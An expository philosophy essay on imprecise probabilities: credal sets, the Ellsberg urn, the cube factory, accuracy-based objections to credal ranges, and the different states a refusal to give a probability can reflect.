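# Wide probability intervals and refusing to assign a probability

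## A single probability, a range of probabilities, and no probability

A person who is asked how likely humanity is to go extinct before 2100 might give a single probability, such as 5%, give a range, such as 0.1% to 20%, or refuse to give a probability. Philosophers who study rational belief disagree about whether a reasonable person may give anything other than a single number. A narrower question is whether a wide range and a refusal differ, or whether both mean "I don't know".

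The difference matters when somebody has to make a decision. Suppose a government is considering an expensive protective measure that is worth its cost only if the probability of extinction is above 30%. The person who answered "5%" has a reason to oppose it, and so does the person who gave the range, since every value in the range is below 30%. The refusal gives no reason to support or oppose it. Now suppose a cheaper measure is worth its cost if the probability is above 1%. The person who answered "5%" has a reason to support it, but the range has values on both sides of 1%, so the person who gave it seems no better able to decide than the person who refused. If a wide range and a refusal are equivalent, then philosophers' defences of ranges also defend refusal, and there is no benefit in working out a wide range.

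### Credence, conditioning and expected value

A credence is a person's degree of confidence that a claim is true, on a scale from 0 to 1. A sharp credence is a single number, such as 0.05. According to the traditional theory, Bayesianism, a rational person has a sharp credence in every claim she can consider, and her credences obey the rules of probability. Mahtani's handbook chapter *Imprecise Probabilities* starts with a shuffled pack of cards. Six of the 52 cards are red picture cards, so a person who knows only that the pack is normal should have a credence of 6/52, or about 0.115, that the top card is one of them.

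Under the rules, no credence is below 0, and a claim that must be true has credence 1. If two claims cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true is the sum of their credences. The top card cannot be both a red picture card and a black one, so the credence that it is a picture card is 6/52 + 6/52 = 12/52. It follows from the rules that the credences in a claim and its denial add up to 1.

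Conditioning is the standard rule for learning. After learning some evidence E and nothing else, a person's new credence in a claim X should be her old credence in "X and E" divided by her old credence in E:

p(X | E) = p(X and E) / p(E)

Suppose she glimpses the top card and sees only that it is red. Her credence had been 26/52 in "red" and 6/52 in "red picture card", so her new credence in "red picture card" is 6/26, about 0.23, which is double the old one.

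Expected value connects credences to choices. The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A ticket that pays $100 if the top card is a red picture card, and nothing otherwise, has an expected value of $100 × 6/52, or about $11.54. On the traditional theory, a rational person chooses the option with the highest expected value.

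### The credal set and the committee

We can calculate probabilities for cards. Mahtani contrasts them with the claim that it will snow in London on New Year's Day 2026, which was years away when she wrote. There is no obvious number to assign to this claim, but a person may still think snow on that day is unlikely, far from impossible, and more likely than snow on Midsummer's Day. Mahtani suggests that ranges might capture this attitude, such as 0.1 to 0.4 for New Year's Day and 0.01 to 0.05 for Midsummer's Day.

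The usual way to make the idea exact is to replace the single probability function with a set of them. A probability function assigns a sharp credence to every claim at issue, following the rules above. The set that represents a person's state of belief is called their credal set. For any claim, the lower probability is the bottom of the range of values that these functions assign, the upper probability is the top, and the credal interval is the range between them. The upper probability of a claim equals 1 minus the lower probability of its denial. So if a person's credal interval for extinction by 2100 runs from 0.1% to 20%, their interval for humanity surviving to 2100 runs from 80% to 99.9%.

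Carr (2019), in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*, describes the credal set as a committee whose members each hold sharp credences and which decides only by unanimous vote. If every member has a credence above 0.5 in a claim, the person is more confident than not that it is true. Where the members disagree, the person has no settled view. Suppose the person with the 0.1% to 20% range compares extinction with drawing the only white ball from a bag of 20, which has a 5% chance. Some members put extinction above 5% and some put it below, so she is neither more confident of extinction nor less. She is not equally confident of the two either, because then raising the chance of drawing white to 6% would make her more confident of drawing white than of extinction, and the committee is still split at 6%.

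Betting prices can illustrate the same idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal appendix* explains that the mathematician Bruno de Finetti assumed that a person who will not buy a bet at some price must be willing to sell it at that price. This gives every bet a single fair price, and the fair prices behave like sharp probabilities. C. A. B. Smith dropped the assumption in 1961. On his approach, the lower probability of a claim is the most a person would pay for a bet that returns $1 if the claim is true, and the upper probability is the least she would accept for selling that bet. Setting aside the difficulty of collecting on a bet about extinction, the person who said "5%" buys below five cents and sells above it. The person with the range buys at up to a tenth of a cent, sells at twenty cents or more, and does neither at prices in between. The person who refused has named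 no prices, but she may still have prices at which she would bet.

### The Ellsberg urn

The best-known evidence that people do not always act on sharp credences comes from a choice between bets on an urn. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg (1961) argued that many reasonable people neither follow the standard axioms of rational choice in situations like this one nor wish to. The urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion (Ellsberg's original version has black instead of blue). Someone draws one ball at random. A person first chooses between a bet on red and a bet on blue, and then, separately, between a bet on "red or yellow" and a bet on "blue or yellow".

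| Bet | Red | Blue | Yellow | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | $0 | $0 | $33.33 |
| Blue | $0 | $100 | $0 | $0 to $66.67 |
| Red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 | $33.33 to $100 |
| Blue or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 | $66.67 |

Ellsberg reported that people very frequently prefer the bet on red in the first choice and the bet on "blue or yellow" in the second. No single probability function fits both preferences. Let r, b and y be the person's credences in red, blue and yellow, and suppose she maximises expected value. If she prefers red to blue, then r > b. If she prefers "blue or yellow" to "red or yellow", then b + y > r + y, and subtracting y from both sides gives b > r, which contradicts the first inequality. This holds for any prize she would rather have than nothing.

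The pattern violates what the statistician L. J. Savage called the Sure-thing Principle. If two bets pay the same amount when the ball is yellow, that amount should not affect which bet a person prefers. The two pairs differ only in that amount, which is nothing in the first pair and $100 in the second. Some of the people Ellsberg questioned obeyed the principle, and others violated it and felt guilty. After thinking it over, a number of them, including Savage, decided to keep their choices.

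Ellsberg acknowledged that these observations were informal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) cites later experiments that found the pattern robust and others that suggest it is rarer than usually supposed. It also reports a rival explanation by Al-Najjar and Weinstein. People offered a bet in ordinary life have reason to suspect that the other party knows something, and a person who carries this suspicion over to the urn can make Ellsberg's choices while her credences stay sharp. The urn experiments are therefore decent evidence of the choices many people make, but they cannot settle whether those choices are right.

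A credal set represents the state of information quite naturally. It contains every function that gives red 1/3, blue some value λ between 0 and 2/3, and yellow the remaining 2/3 − λ. The credence in red is sharp, while blue and yellow each have the credal interval [0, 2/3]. The last column of the table shows the effect on the bets. The committee members all agree on the expected values of only the two popular bets. This makes an aversion to unknown odds understandable, but choosing a bet using a credal set also requires a decision rule, and there are several competing ones.

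The urn also shows that intervals omit some of the information in the set. The intervals for blue and yellow alone don't show that "blue or yellow" has a credence of exactly 2/3. The set preserves this, because every function in it gives blue and yellow probabilities that add up to 2/3. The links between claims also matter for learning, where the usual rule is to condition each function in the set on the evidence separately. Suppose a reliable witness reports that the ball is not yellow. A function that gave blue the value λ now gives red (1/3) / (1/3 + λ), which is 1 if λ was 0 and 1/3 if λ was 2/3. The credence in red was sharp before the report and afterwards has the interval [1/3, 1], because how strongly the report supports red depends on how many of the 60 balls are blue.

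### Confidence intervals, unknown chances and hidden numbers

A credal interval is easy to mistake for a confidence interval, but a confidence interval is calculated from a sample. Suppose a statistician draws a ball from the urn 100 times, replacing it each time, and gets blue 40 times. A standard method gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 30% to 50% for the share of blue balls. The 95% means that if the whole procedure were repeated many times, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true share. A credal interval doesn't require a sample and has no such percentage. It also doesn't imply that values near its middle are better guesses than values near its ends, so someone whose credal interval is 0.1% to 20% has not said that 10% is a better guess than 1%.

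The interval is also different from a range of possible values for an unknown true chance, where "chance" means a physical feature of the set-up such as the bias of a coin. A person can know little about the chance and still have a sharp credence. Mahtani describes a coin picked at random from a bag, whose chance of heads could be anything from 0.2 to 0.8. For every coin in the bag with chance v of heads, there is exactly one with chance 1 − v. The biases cancel out, so a credence of exactly 0.5 in heads is permissible even if none of the coins is fair. Philosophers disagree about what a person should think if she knows the range of chances but nothing about the bag.

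The remaining confusion is between imprecise and indeterminate credences, which Levi (1985) distinguished in *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment*. A credence is imprecise, in Levi's terms, if it is sharp but the person cannot say exactly what it is, much as she may know only that her weight is between 60 and 65 kilograms. The set of functions is then a list of rival hypotheses about the contents of a "black box", a metaphor Levi took from the statistician I. J. Good, and exactly one hypothesis is correct. Better questioning would shorten the list. A credence is indeterminate if the box itself contains more than one function and the person may use any of them to work out expected values. In that case, there is no single right number for more introspection to find.

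Sharp Bayesians can accept imprecision in Levi's sense without changing their view. Their theory of ideal rationality can allow that people forget things and calculate badly, and so fail to live up to the single probability function they are committed to. Carr, who defends sharp credences, grants that in humans there is typically no psychological difference between a credence of 0.8 and one of 0.8000000000000001. Levi objected to the single function as an ideal. He held that even superhuman reasoners should sometimes have indeterminate credences, and that declining to settle on a number can express "a very clear and cool judgment" that the evidence supports none.

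The distinction affects which choices are rational in the Ellsberg urn. Suppose the person has a hidden sharp credence in blue. If it is below 1/3, she should bet on red in the first choice and "red or yellow" in the second. If it is above 1/3, she should bet on blue and then on "blue or yellow". If it is exactly 1/3, she has no reason to prefer either bet in either choice. The common pattern of preferring red to blue and "blue or yellow" to "red or yellow" is therefore a mistake whatever her credence is, whether or not she knows it. If her credence is indeterminate, then on Levi's account each bet is best under some permissible probability function, and she need not use the same function for both choices. She may therefore bet on red in the first and "blue or yellow" in the second.

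Most later writers use "imprecise" for both conditions, which makes the literature harder to read. Strictly, a credal interval is indeterminate in Levi's sense. Someone who says "between 0.1% and 20%" could mean either condition, and a listener usually cannot tell which.

### The main traditions

John Maynard Keynes argued in his *Treatise on Probability* (1921) that some pairs of probabilities cannot be compared in size. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* notes, however, that he took probability to be a logical relation between propositions, so it is unclear whether he would have approved of credal sets. Levi developed the credal set from the 1970s on to describe what a rational person is committed to when evidence does not single out one probability function. In 1991 the statistician Peter Walley built a general theory of lower and upper probabilities based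 on buying and selling prices. *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp* (Elga 2010) quotes a passage in which Walley named lack of information as the most important source of imprecision. The sharp Bayesians, from Frank Ramsey, de Finetti and Savage to Elga and Carr, take the opposing side. Carr argues that murky evidence calls at most for uncertainty about which sharp credence to have.

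## Whether evidence can call for a range instead of a single number

Levi held that evidence sometimes supports no single number, even for a reasoner without human limitations. The philosophers James Joyce and Mark Kaplan agree. Their case for ranges has four steps:

1. A person's credence in a claim should match her evidence about it.
2. Sparse or conflicting evidence does not single out a number.
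3. A sharp credence still settles whether the claim is more likely, less likely or exactly as likely as any other claim.
4. A person with a sharp credence on such evidence therefore claims more than her evidence supports, and she should have a range instead.

The first step relies on the idea that precise evidence warrants a precise credence and imprecise evidence warrants an imprecise one. Lyon (2017), in *Vague Credence*, calls this the character matching principle. He finds it very plausible and assumes it, but knows of no argument for or against it.

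Carr discusses a standard example of evidence that doesn't single out one number. A stranger pulls three things out of a bag: a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. Nothing seems to favour a probability of 0.44 that the next object is toothpaste over 0.21 or 0.78. Evidence can also be plentiful but conflicting, as in a trial where both sides have argued well. Defenders of ranges disagree about how common such evidence is. Some include all evidence that does not fix an objective chance, which would cover nearly all evidence outside games of chance.

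A coin illustrates the third step. The chance of at least one head in two tosses of a fair coin is 0.75. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this with the chance of a global temperature rise of more than four degrees by 2080 to show how much a sharp credence settles. Somebody with a credence of 0.75001 in the rise must judge it more likely than getting a head, and somebody with 0.7497 must judge it less likely. In Joyce's more elaborate case, a person knows nothing about a coin's bias and treats every bias as equally likely. Every number of heads in the next 100 tosses, from 0 to 100, is then equally likely for her, so her credence in fewer than 17 heads is 17/101. This exceeds the chance of rolling a one with a fair die by 1/606. Joyce doubts that a person who knows nothing about the coin is in a position to call it a mistake to bet $100 on the die instead.

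In a passage that Elga quotes, Joyce calls ranges "the proper response to unspecific evidence". Kaplan likewise objects to sharp credences as an ideal, not just because people fall short of it, but because they leave no room for indecision. An undecided person, unlike an indifferent one, has not judged two options equally good. Kaplan thinks thin evidence can require indecision.

### Weight of evidence and resilience

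Carr accepts that a sharp credence settles every comparison, but she denies that having one means claiming to know something about the world. A credence of 0.5 in heads is a fact about how far a person relies on heads when she reasons and bets. That person can consistently say that she has no idea what the coin's chance of heads is and doubts that it is 0.5.

Knowing that a coin is fair still differs from knowing nothing about it. Keynes distinguished the weight of evidence (roughly, how much of it there is) from its balance (how far it favours one side). A credence of 0.5 has a lot of weight behind it after a hundred tosses, half of them heads, but none if it rests on symmetry alone. Joyce argues that a credence of 0.5 in both cases hides this difference, which a range shows.

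Defenders of sharp credences usually reply that the difference shows in how easily the credence changes. Suppose two people each have a beta distribution over the coin's possible biases. One has Beta(1,1), which makes all biases equally likely. The other has Beta(100,100), which is concentrated around 0.5, as if she had started from Beta(1,1) and then seen 99 heads and 99 tails. With Beta(a,b), the credence in heads on the next toss is a/(a + b), and each observed head adds 1 to a.

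| Distribution | Credence in heads | After one head | After three heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1,1) | 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.8 |
| Beta(100,100) | 0.5 | 0.502 | 0.507 |

Philosophers call this stability resilience. It answers the charge that a sharp Bayesian cannot represent thin evidence, because her credences about the coin's bias and about what she would think after further tosses reflect how much evidence she has. However, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, resilience cannot justify preferring a bet on the fair coin to the same bet on the unknown one. Both bets have the same expected value if the credence is 0.5 in each case. A new rule could give extra value to resilient credences, but it would depart from the standard theory about as far as ranges do. How much this matters depends on whether the preference is rational, which is also the dispute over Ellsberg's urn.

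The width of a range is not a straightforward measure of the weight of evidence either. Lyon describes an urn with 100 balls, of which 30 are black and the rest are red or blue in an unknown proportion, so a person's credal interval for drawing a blue ball is [0, 0.7]. A trustworthy friend tells her that there are between 30 and 60 blue balls, and the interval narrows to [0.3, 0.6]. An even more trustworthy friend then convinces her that the first one was lying, and it widens back to about [0, 0.7]. She has more evidence than she started with, but the interval is no narrower. Its width reflects how specific her evidence is, and evidence can become less specific as it accumulates.

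### The cube factory

Resilience also doesn't explain where the first number comes from. The person with Beta(1,1) got 0.5 by applying the principle of indifference, under which she should give equal credence to each possibility in a set if she has no more reason to believe one than another. If the principle always worked, even the sparsest evidence would determine a single number, and the argument for ranges would fail at its second step.

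Bas van Fraassen's cube factory is a well-known counterexample. A factory makes cubes with edges of up to 1 metre, and a person knows nothing else about its output. If she spreads her credence equally over edge lengths, her credence that the next cube has an edge of half a metre or less should be 1/2. But a half-metre cube has faces of 1/4 of a square metre, and the largest possible face is 1 square metre, so spreading her credence equally over areas gives 1/4. The half-metre cube's volume is 1/8 of a cubic metre, so spreading her credence equally over volumes gives 1/8. She is equally ignorant of the cube's edge length, face area and volume.

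She could average the three answers to get 7/24, or about 0.29, but that applies the principle of indifference again, to a list of descriptions that somebody had to choose. If she knew that a machine picked the edge length at random, she would have a reason to prefer 1/2, but she would also have more evidence. Jon Williamson, who defends a form of the principle, accepts that its results depend on the language used to describe the problem and argues that the choice of language encodes some of a person's evidence. This seems right for scientists with established ways of measuring things, but it is less convincing for someone who knows nothing about the factory except the maximum size.

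The problem also arises in climate science, where scientists can describe ice in clouds by how long it stays there or how fast it falls, two inversely related quantities. Chandler, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, shows that no sharp probability function can treat equal intervals of both quantities equally. A credal set containing every probability function can, but it rules nothing out, so for the cube it gives the vacuous interval from 0 to 1. A set containing only the three functions above gives the more useful interval [1/8, 1/2], but it depends on an arbitrary list of descriptions.

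The cube factory shows that the principle of indifference does not always produce a unique number, but not that a person is wrong to have a sharp credence about the cube. The problem is less serious for a coin with two sides, where 0.5 is the natural answer and, Carr suspects, the one most people would bet on.

### Uncertainty about which credence is right

A sharp Bayesian can also accept that the evidence doesn't single out one number. Permissive Bayesians hold that a person may then adopt any one of several sharp credences. Carr proposes instead that a person with unclear evidence should be uncertain about which sharp credence is right. Suppose she has good evidence that she tends to be overconfident about some topic, and equally good evidence that she tends to be underconfident about it. She has no reason to move her credence either way, but she should be fairly sure that it isn't exactly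 the credence her evidence supports.

Carr also replies to the principle that credences should match the evidence. She accepts that unclear evidence should make some difference to what a person thinks, but denies that the credence itself has to become unclear. Suppose she promises to pay somebody £100 for wearing neon yellow trousers to a lecture, and he turns up in a borderline shade. It may be indeterminate whether she owes him the money, but it doesn't follow that she must pay him in some indeterminate way, such as hiding £100 near him. Similarly, it can be indeterminate which credence the evidence requires without the person having to hold an indeterminate credence.

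Judging by the analogy, the defender of ranges needs a separate argument that a gap in the rules for belief calls for a matching gap in the belief. A drawback of Carr's view is that the onlooker with the jellyfish gets no advice from it about what credence to have. Carr intends this, because on her view rationality requires the onlooker to withhold judgement about which credence is rational. But the onlooker still relies on a particular number and cannot defend it over nearby ones, which was Joyce and Kaplan's original objection.

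### Weights on the members of the credal set

A person who is uncertain which probability function is right could give each one a weight and use the weighted average. Carr argues that defenders of ranges have their own reason to introduce weights. Each function is either in the credal set or out of it, but unclear evidence seldom justifies such an exact boundary, so it is natural to let some functions count for more than others. Carr sees no difference between these weights and the person's credences about which function her evidence supports. The weighted average is a single credence, which she can use to make decisions.

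The standard answer is that the weights are as arbitrary as the number they replace. The person whose credal interval for extinction by 2100 is 0.1% to 20% might average three functions from her set, which put the probability at 0.1%, 5% and 20%. Equal weights give an average of about 8.4%, while weights of 60%, 30% and 10% give about 3.6%. A protective measure that is worth taking only above 5% is therefore justified under the first set of weights but not the second. If her evidence does not favor either 3.6% or 8.4% over the other, it is hard to see how it could favor one set of weights. She could refuse to settle on one set, but then she would have a range of averages. Carr concedes that a rule for averaging does not provide a procedure for reaching a number, because a person can be just as uncertain about the weights.

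Averaging also loses judgements on which all the functions agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example about groups of people that also applies to one person's credal set. Suppose two functions treat claims X and Y as independent, so that learning one doesn't change the probability of the other. One function gives each claim 1/3, and so gives "X and Y" 1/9. The other gives each claim 2/3, and so gives "X and Y" 4/9. With equal weights, each claim averages 1/2 and "X and Y" averages 5/18. Independence would require 1/2 × 1/2, or 1/4, so the claims are no longer independent on the average function.

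This is the correct result if exactly one of the functions is right and the person doesn't know which. Learning X is then evidence for the function that gives both claims 2/3, so it should raise her credence in Y. But if her credence is indeterminate in Levi's sense, no function is the right one, and averaging them introduces a connection between X and Y that she never believed in. A person who denies that there is a right function therefore has no obvious use for weights.

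Lyon also puts weights on credence functions, but he insists that a weight is the degree to which a function belongs to the credal set, much as a patch of colour can be red to some degree, and not a higher-order probability. He represents his own credence in rain with weights that follow a Beta(21,6) curve, which peaks at 0.8. He grants that his evidence cannot distinguish a second parameter of 6 from one of 6.1, but thinks the curve is still a more accurate picture of his credence than the single number 0.8 or the interval [0.7, 0.9].

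### Arbitrary endpoints

Sharp Bayesians make the same complaint about ranges. If the evidence about the bag doesn't justify 0.44 over 0.45, they argue, it doesn't justify [0.2, 0.8] over [0.2, 0.80001] either. Rinard (2017), in *Imprecise Probability and Higher Order Vagueness*, illustrates the problem with the claim that you will find a four-leaf clover tomorrow. The upper endpoint could be 0.0001, 0.00009 or 0.000121, and any choice looks arbitrary.

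Carr considers three responses. First, a defender of ranges could say that many different ranges are permissible. But a sharp Bayesian can say the same about sharp credences, which removes the reason to prefer ranges. Second, the defender could require the vacuous interval, [0, 1], whenever a person does not know the chances. But people hardly ever know the chances, so they would have this interval for virtually every uncertain claim. This is absurd, because people can surely be more confident of some things than others without knowing any chances. The third response, which Rinard and Lyon develop, is that the endpoints are vague.

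Rinard compares the endpoint of an interval with the boundary of "tall". In a row of coins with known chances of heads from 0 to 1, you are clearly more confident that a coin with a 0.7 chance will land heads than that you will find the clover, and clearly not more confident of heads on a coin with a chance of 0. But there is no exact chance in between at which you start to be more confident of heads. A sharp credence in finding the clover sets such a boundary, and a credal interval with exact endpoints sets two, with a zone between them where the comparison is indeterminate. Adding a category for borderline cases of the borderline creates more boundaries.

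Rinard's solution is to read intervals more modestly. On what she calls the minimal interpretation, an interval from c to d accurately describes a person's attitude to a claim if the person is more confident of it than of anything in which their credence is below c, and less confident of it than of anything in which their credence is above d. Nothing follows about the numbers inside the interval. If [0, 0.5] is accurate for the clover, so are [0, 0.7] and [0, 0.8], and none of them has to be the best. A drawback is that there may be no complete description of what a person believes, only a series of more and less specific ones. Rinard acknowledges that her view also requires a departure from classical logic, and she leaves its full defence for elsewhere.

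Lyon treats credal sets as imperfect models. If somebody learns that there are "about 30" black balls in his urn of 100, the evidence no longer supports [0, 0.7] for blue, or any other exact interval. The appropriate credence is vague, though an interval can approximate it. He borrows David Christensen's comparison to a map of Lake Champlain. The lake has no exact southernmost point, but a map that shows it stretching between two latitudes is far better than one that marks it at a single latitude. Patrick Maher objected that some credences, such as the credence that there is intelligent life in the Andromeda galaxy, are much vaguer than the edges of a lake. Maher regards single numbers as a simplification too, but prefers them because they are easier to use.

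The appeal to vagueness answers the worry about arbitrary endpoints, but a sharp Bayesian can make it too, as Maher does. The dispute is then about which simplification loses less. Ranges have an advantage here that the arbitrariness objection leaves out. If a person's sharp credence in extinction moves from 5% to 6%, she goes from thinking extinction less likely than a 5.5% chance to thinking it more likely. If the top of her credal interval moves from 20% to 21%, she goes from thinking extinction less likely than a 20.5% chance to having no settled view about which is more likely. An arbitrary endpoint can make her too decided or too undecided, but it doesn't reverse her judgment.

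### The accuracy argument against ranges

Some philosophers hold that the point of having credences is to be accurate, and that any rule about evidence must be justified by how it serves accuracy. On this approach, a credence is more accurate the closer it is to 1 if the claim is true, or to 0 if it is false. A scoring rule expresses this accuracy as a number.

Suppose a forecaster's credence in rain tomorrow is 60%, and her penalty is the distance between her forecast and the truth, with rain counting as 1 and no rain as 0. If she reports 0.6, her expected penalty is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48. If she reports 1, it is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, so she expects to do better by exaggerating. If the penalty is the squared distance instead, reporting 0.6 gives an expected penalty of 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24, and any other report gives a higher one (reporting 1 gives 0.4). Unlike plain distance,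 squared distance is a strictly proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster always expects a better score from reporting her own credence than from any other report.

Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved in 2012 that no strictly proper scoring rule with numerical scores exists for ranges. So, according to *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025), any such rule either fails to guarantee that honesty is best or allows more precise forecasts to dominate some imprecise ones. One forecast dominates another if it never scores worse and sometimes scores better.

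Schoenfield (2017), in *The Accuracy and Rationality of Imprecise Credences*, uses a related result against the claim that evidence can require a range. Her example is a coin whose chance of heads is known only to be between 0.05 and 0.95. According to Joyce, a person should have a credal set that covers the whole of that interval. Schoenfield makes three assumptions about any numerical measure of accuracy for ranges:

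- For sharp credences, it agrees with a plausible measure of their accuracy, on which small changes in credence make only small differences to the score.
- Its scores run from 0, for complete confidence in the falsehood, to 1, for complete confidence in the truth.
- No belief state that obeys the rules of probability, whether sharp or a range, is dominated by another.

It follows that some sharp credence is exactly as accurate as the range, however the coin lands. As a sharp credence in heads rises from 0 to 1, the score it gets if the coin lands heads rises continuously from 0 to 1, so some sharp credence must get the same score as the range. The two must also get the same score if the coin lands tails, because otherwise one would dominate the other, which contradicts the third assumption.

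Schoenfield adds a principle that she thinks anyone who derives rational requirements from accuracy should accept: a belief state cannot be required if, on every acceptable measure of accuracy, some alternative is at least as accurate in all circumstances. It follows that no evidence about the coin can require a range. She argues that the ranges Joyce recommends do no better if accuracy scores are not numbers.

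A tie does not make the range less accurate than the sharp credence. Schoenfield still argues that ranges are impermissible for anyone who wants to base all rational requirements on accuracy and keep the rule that credences should match known chances. The tie helps show why, because if a range is exactly as accurate as 0.5, accuracy alone gives no reason to prefer 0.5 for a coin known to be fair, where everyone agrees that 0.5 is required.

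The argument is most awkward for Joyce, who believes both that evidence can require ranges and that rules of evidence have "no independent normative status" apart from accuracy. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2016), in *Scoring Imprecise Credences*, use a slightly generalised version of the 2012 theorem to argue that he cannot hold both views. The paper's subtitle, *A Mildly Immodest Proposal*, suggests another way to resolve the conflict, which is to weaken strict propriety. Strict propriety requires every belief state to be immodest, meaning the most accurate one by its own lights, and a weaker requirement leaves more room for ranges. Somebody who thinks that respecting evidence matters for its own sake, and not only as a means to accuracy, can accept Schoenfield's result and keep ranges. Schoenfield therefore concludes only that if ranges are ever required, rationality requires more than an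 interest in accuracy can justify.

Jason Konek defends ranges on grounds of accuracy, but he does not think they should have scoring rules just like those for sharp credences. According to Singh and colleagues, he treats the impossibility as a feature of imprecision. He scores ranges using the Hurwicz criterion, which combines the lowest and highest expected scores, weighted by how cautious the person is. This brings accuracy back into the case for ranges, but it relies on an attitude to risk that does not come from the evidence or the truth.

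Singh and colleagues take the position of someone who wants to buy a forecast. They first reproduce a version of the impossibility result. Suppose a scoring rule must guarantee that, whatever the forecaster's credal set, an honest report has at least as high an expected score as any other report under every probability function in that set. Only rules that give every report the same score meet this requirement, and they give her no reason to be honest.

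They then bring in the person who will use the forecast. Suppose the forecaster's credal interval for rain is 50% to 70%, and her pay is a share of the user's eventual profit. If she knows that the user will average the two ends, she can simply report 60%. The user will make the same choice and she will earn the same amount, so she has no incentive to reveal the range. The solution is for the user to tell her only how likely each pair of weights on the two ends is, and to draw the weights at random after receiving her report. The user might then act on any number from 50% to 70%, so a forecaster who reported a narrower interval would risk the user acting on the wrong number for the weights drawn. Her best policy is therefore to report both ends truthfully. The proof requires that every combination of weights could come up and that the user has exactly one best action for each probability.

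This makes it possible to reward an honest range, which the earlier theorems had seemed to rule out. It does not save Joyce's view, because the forecaster's reward depends on the user's profit and a random draw, not on closeness to the truth. Each draw also turns the range into a single number before the user acts. The scheme is useful for finding out whether a forecaster has a range, but it does not settle whether her evidence required one, which is part of the dispute about matching credences to evidence.

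## What refusing to assign a probability can mean

Suppose a survey asks how likely humanity is to go extinct before 2100, and five people leave the answer blank. Each could have a different reason, even though the blanks look the same.

| State | Who leaves the answer blank | What kind of state it is |
|---|---|---|
| Never having considered the claim | Someone who gave up on the survey a page earlier and has never thought about human extinction | No attitude at all |
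| Probability gap | Someone who has thought about the question but has formed no degree of confidence, not even a rough one | Absence of a credence |
| Suspension of judgement | Someone who has weighed the arguments and is neutral about whether it will happen | State of belief |
| Vacuous interval | Someone who has tried to narrow down the probability and can exclude no value from 0 to 1 | State of belief |
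| Withholding a number | Someone who privately thinks 5% but does not want to see it quoted | Act |

People who have never thought about a question are not neutral about it. An agnostic has an attitude to the question of whether God exists. Rocks are not agnostics, as del Rio (2022) observes in *Suspending Belief in Credal Accounts*, and neither are people who have no concept of God. The philosopher Graham Oppy calls people who have never considered the question "innocents".

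A probability gap is harder to tell apart from a vacuous interval, because neither favours any number. One test is to ask how likely it is that humanity will go extinct before 2100 or a fair coin will land heads (or both). Every probability function that gives heads 0.5 gives this compound claim at least 0.5, so someone with a vacuous interval for extinction has the interval [0.5, 1] for the compound claim. Someone with a probability gap for extinction may have no credence in the compound claim either.

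A defender of ranges could try to represent someone with no credence in extinction by using every probability function that agrees with the credences she does have. If none of those credences bears on extinction, the result is the vacuous interval, [0, 1]. If she has a credence of 2% that a pandemic will kill everyone before 2100, the result is [0.02, 1], because extinction cannot be less likely than one of the ways it could happen. But these intervals contain the credences she could consistently adopt, which doesn't show that she has a credence in extinction. She may never have connected the pandemic with the general question.

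Suspending judgement differs from having a credence gap or a vacuous credence, because a person can suspend judgement while having a sharp credence. Del Rio describes a large lottery with one more winning ticket than losing tickets. A person who knows this should have a credence slightly above 0.5 that her ticket will win, but very plausibly she should also suspend judgement on whether it will.

Of the five, only withholding a number is an act. Suspending judgment is a neutral attitude that can last for years, although the verb "suspend" suggests an act. The person who privately thinks 5% would reveal her credence if she had to bet, and her reasons for silence may have nothing to do with her evidence. People can also withhold a number when they don't have one, so a blank answer by itself is poor evidence of what somebody believes.

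The word "agnostic" can also describe more than one state of mind. Ferrari and Incurvati argue in *The Varieties of Agnosticism* (2021) that it covers several stances with a common core, which they call the minimal agnostic attitude. Philosophers who work with credences have still tried to say which credence an agnostic has.

### The agnostic's credence

Bas van Fraassen, who devised the cube factory, gave an influential account of agnosticism in *Laws and Symmetry* (1989). On this account, a person is agnostic about a claim if her credal interval for it starts at 0 and ends anywhere above 0. Agnosticism matters to his philosophy of science, constructive empiricism, which holds that a scientist can accept a theory while remaining agnostic about the unobservable things it describes, such as electrons.

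Three papers in the journal *Analysis* discussed the proposal in 1998. Monton (1998), in *Bayesian agnosticism and constructive empiricism*, argued that it was inadequate, and that Mark Kaplan was wrong to claim that it led to a problem for constructive empiricism. Hájek (1998), in *Agnosticism meets Bayesianism*, also disputed the proposal. Van Fraassen's own contribution was *The Agnostic Subtly Probabilified*.

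Two consequences of the proposal help explain why it met resistance. First, a person whose interval for God's existence is [0, 0.01] counts as agnostic, although she is at least 99% confident that there is no God. Second, the proposal treats a claim and its denial differently. If her interval for God's existence is [0, 0.6], her interval for the denial is [0.4, 1], which does not include 0. She therefore counts as agnostic about the claim that God exists but not about its denial. She counts as agnostic about both only if her interval runs all the way from 0 to 1.

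Friedman (2013), in *Suspended Judgment*, assumes that a person who suspends on a claim also suspends on its denial, but notes that this is "not entirely uncontroversial" and cites Hájek and van Fraassen. She supports the assumption partly with grammar. People say someone is agnostic about *whether* God exists, not agnostic *that* God exists, and asking whether God exists is the same as asking whether God does not exist. The case for treating a claim and its denial differently is stronger in science, where a theory is one detailed account among many and its denial is true if any detail is wrong. But that seems to be a reason to doubt the theory, not to be neutral about it.

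In Hájek's own account, belief corresponds to a credence close to 1 and disbelief to a credence close to 0, and how close depends on the context. An interval from 0 to 1 is close to neither, so it counts as suspension of judgment in every context.

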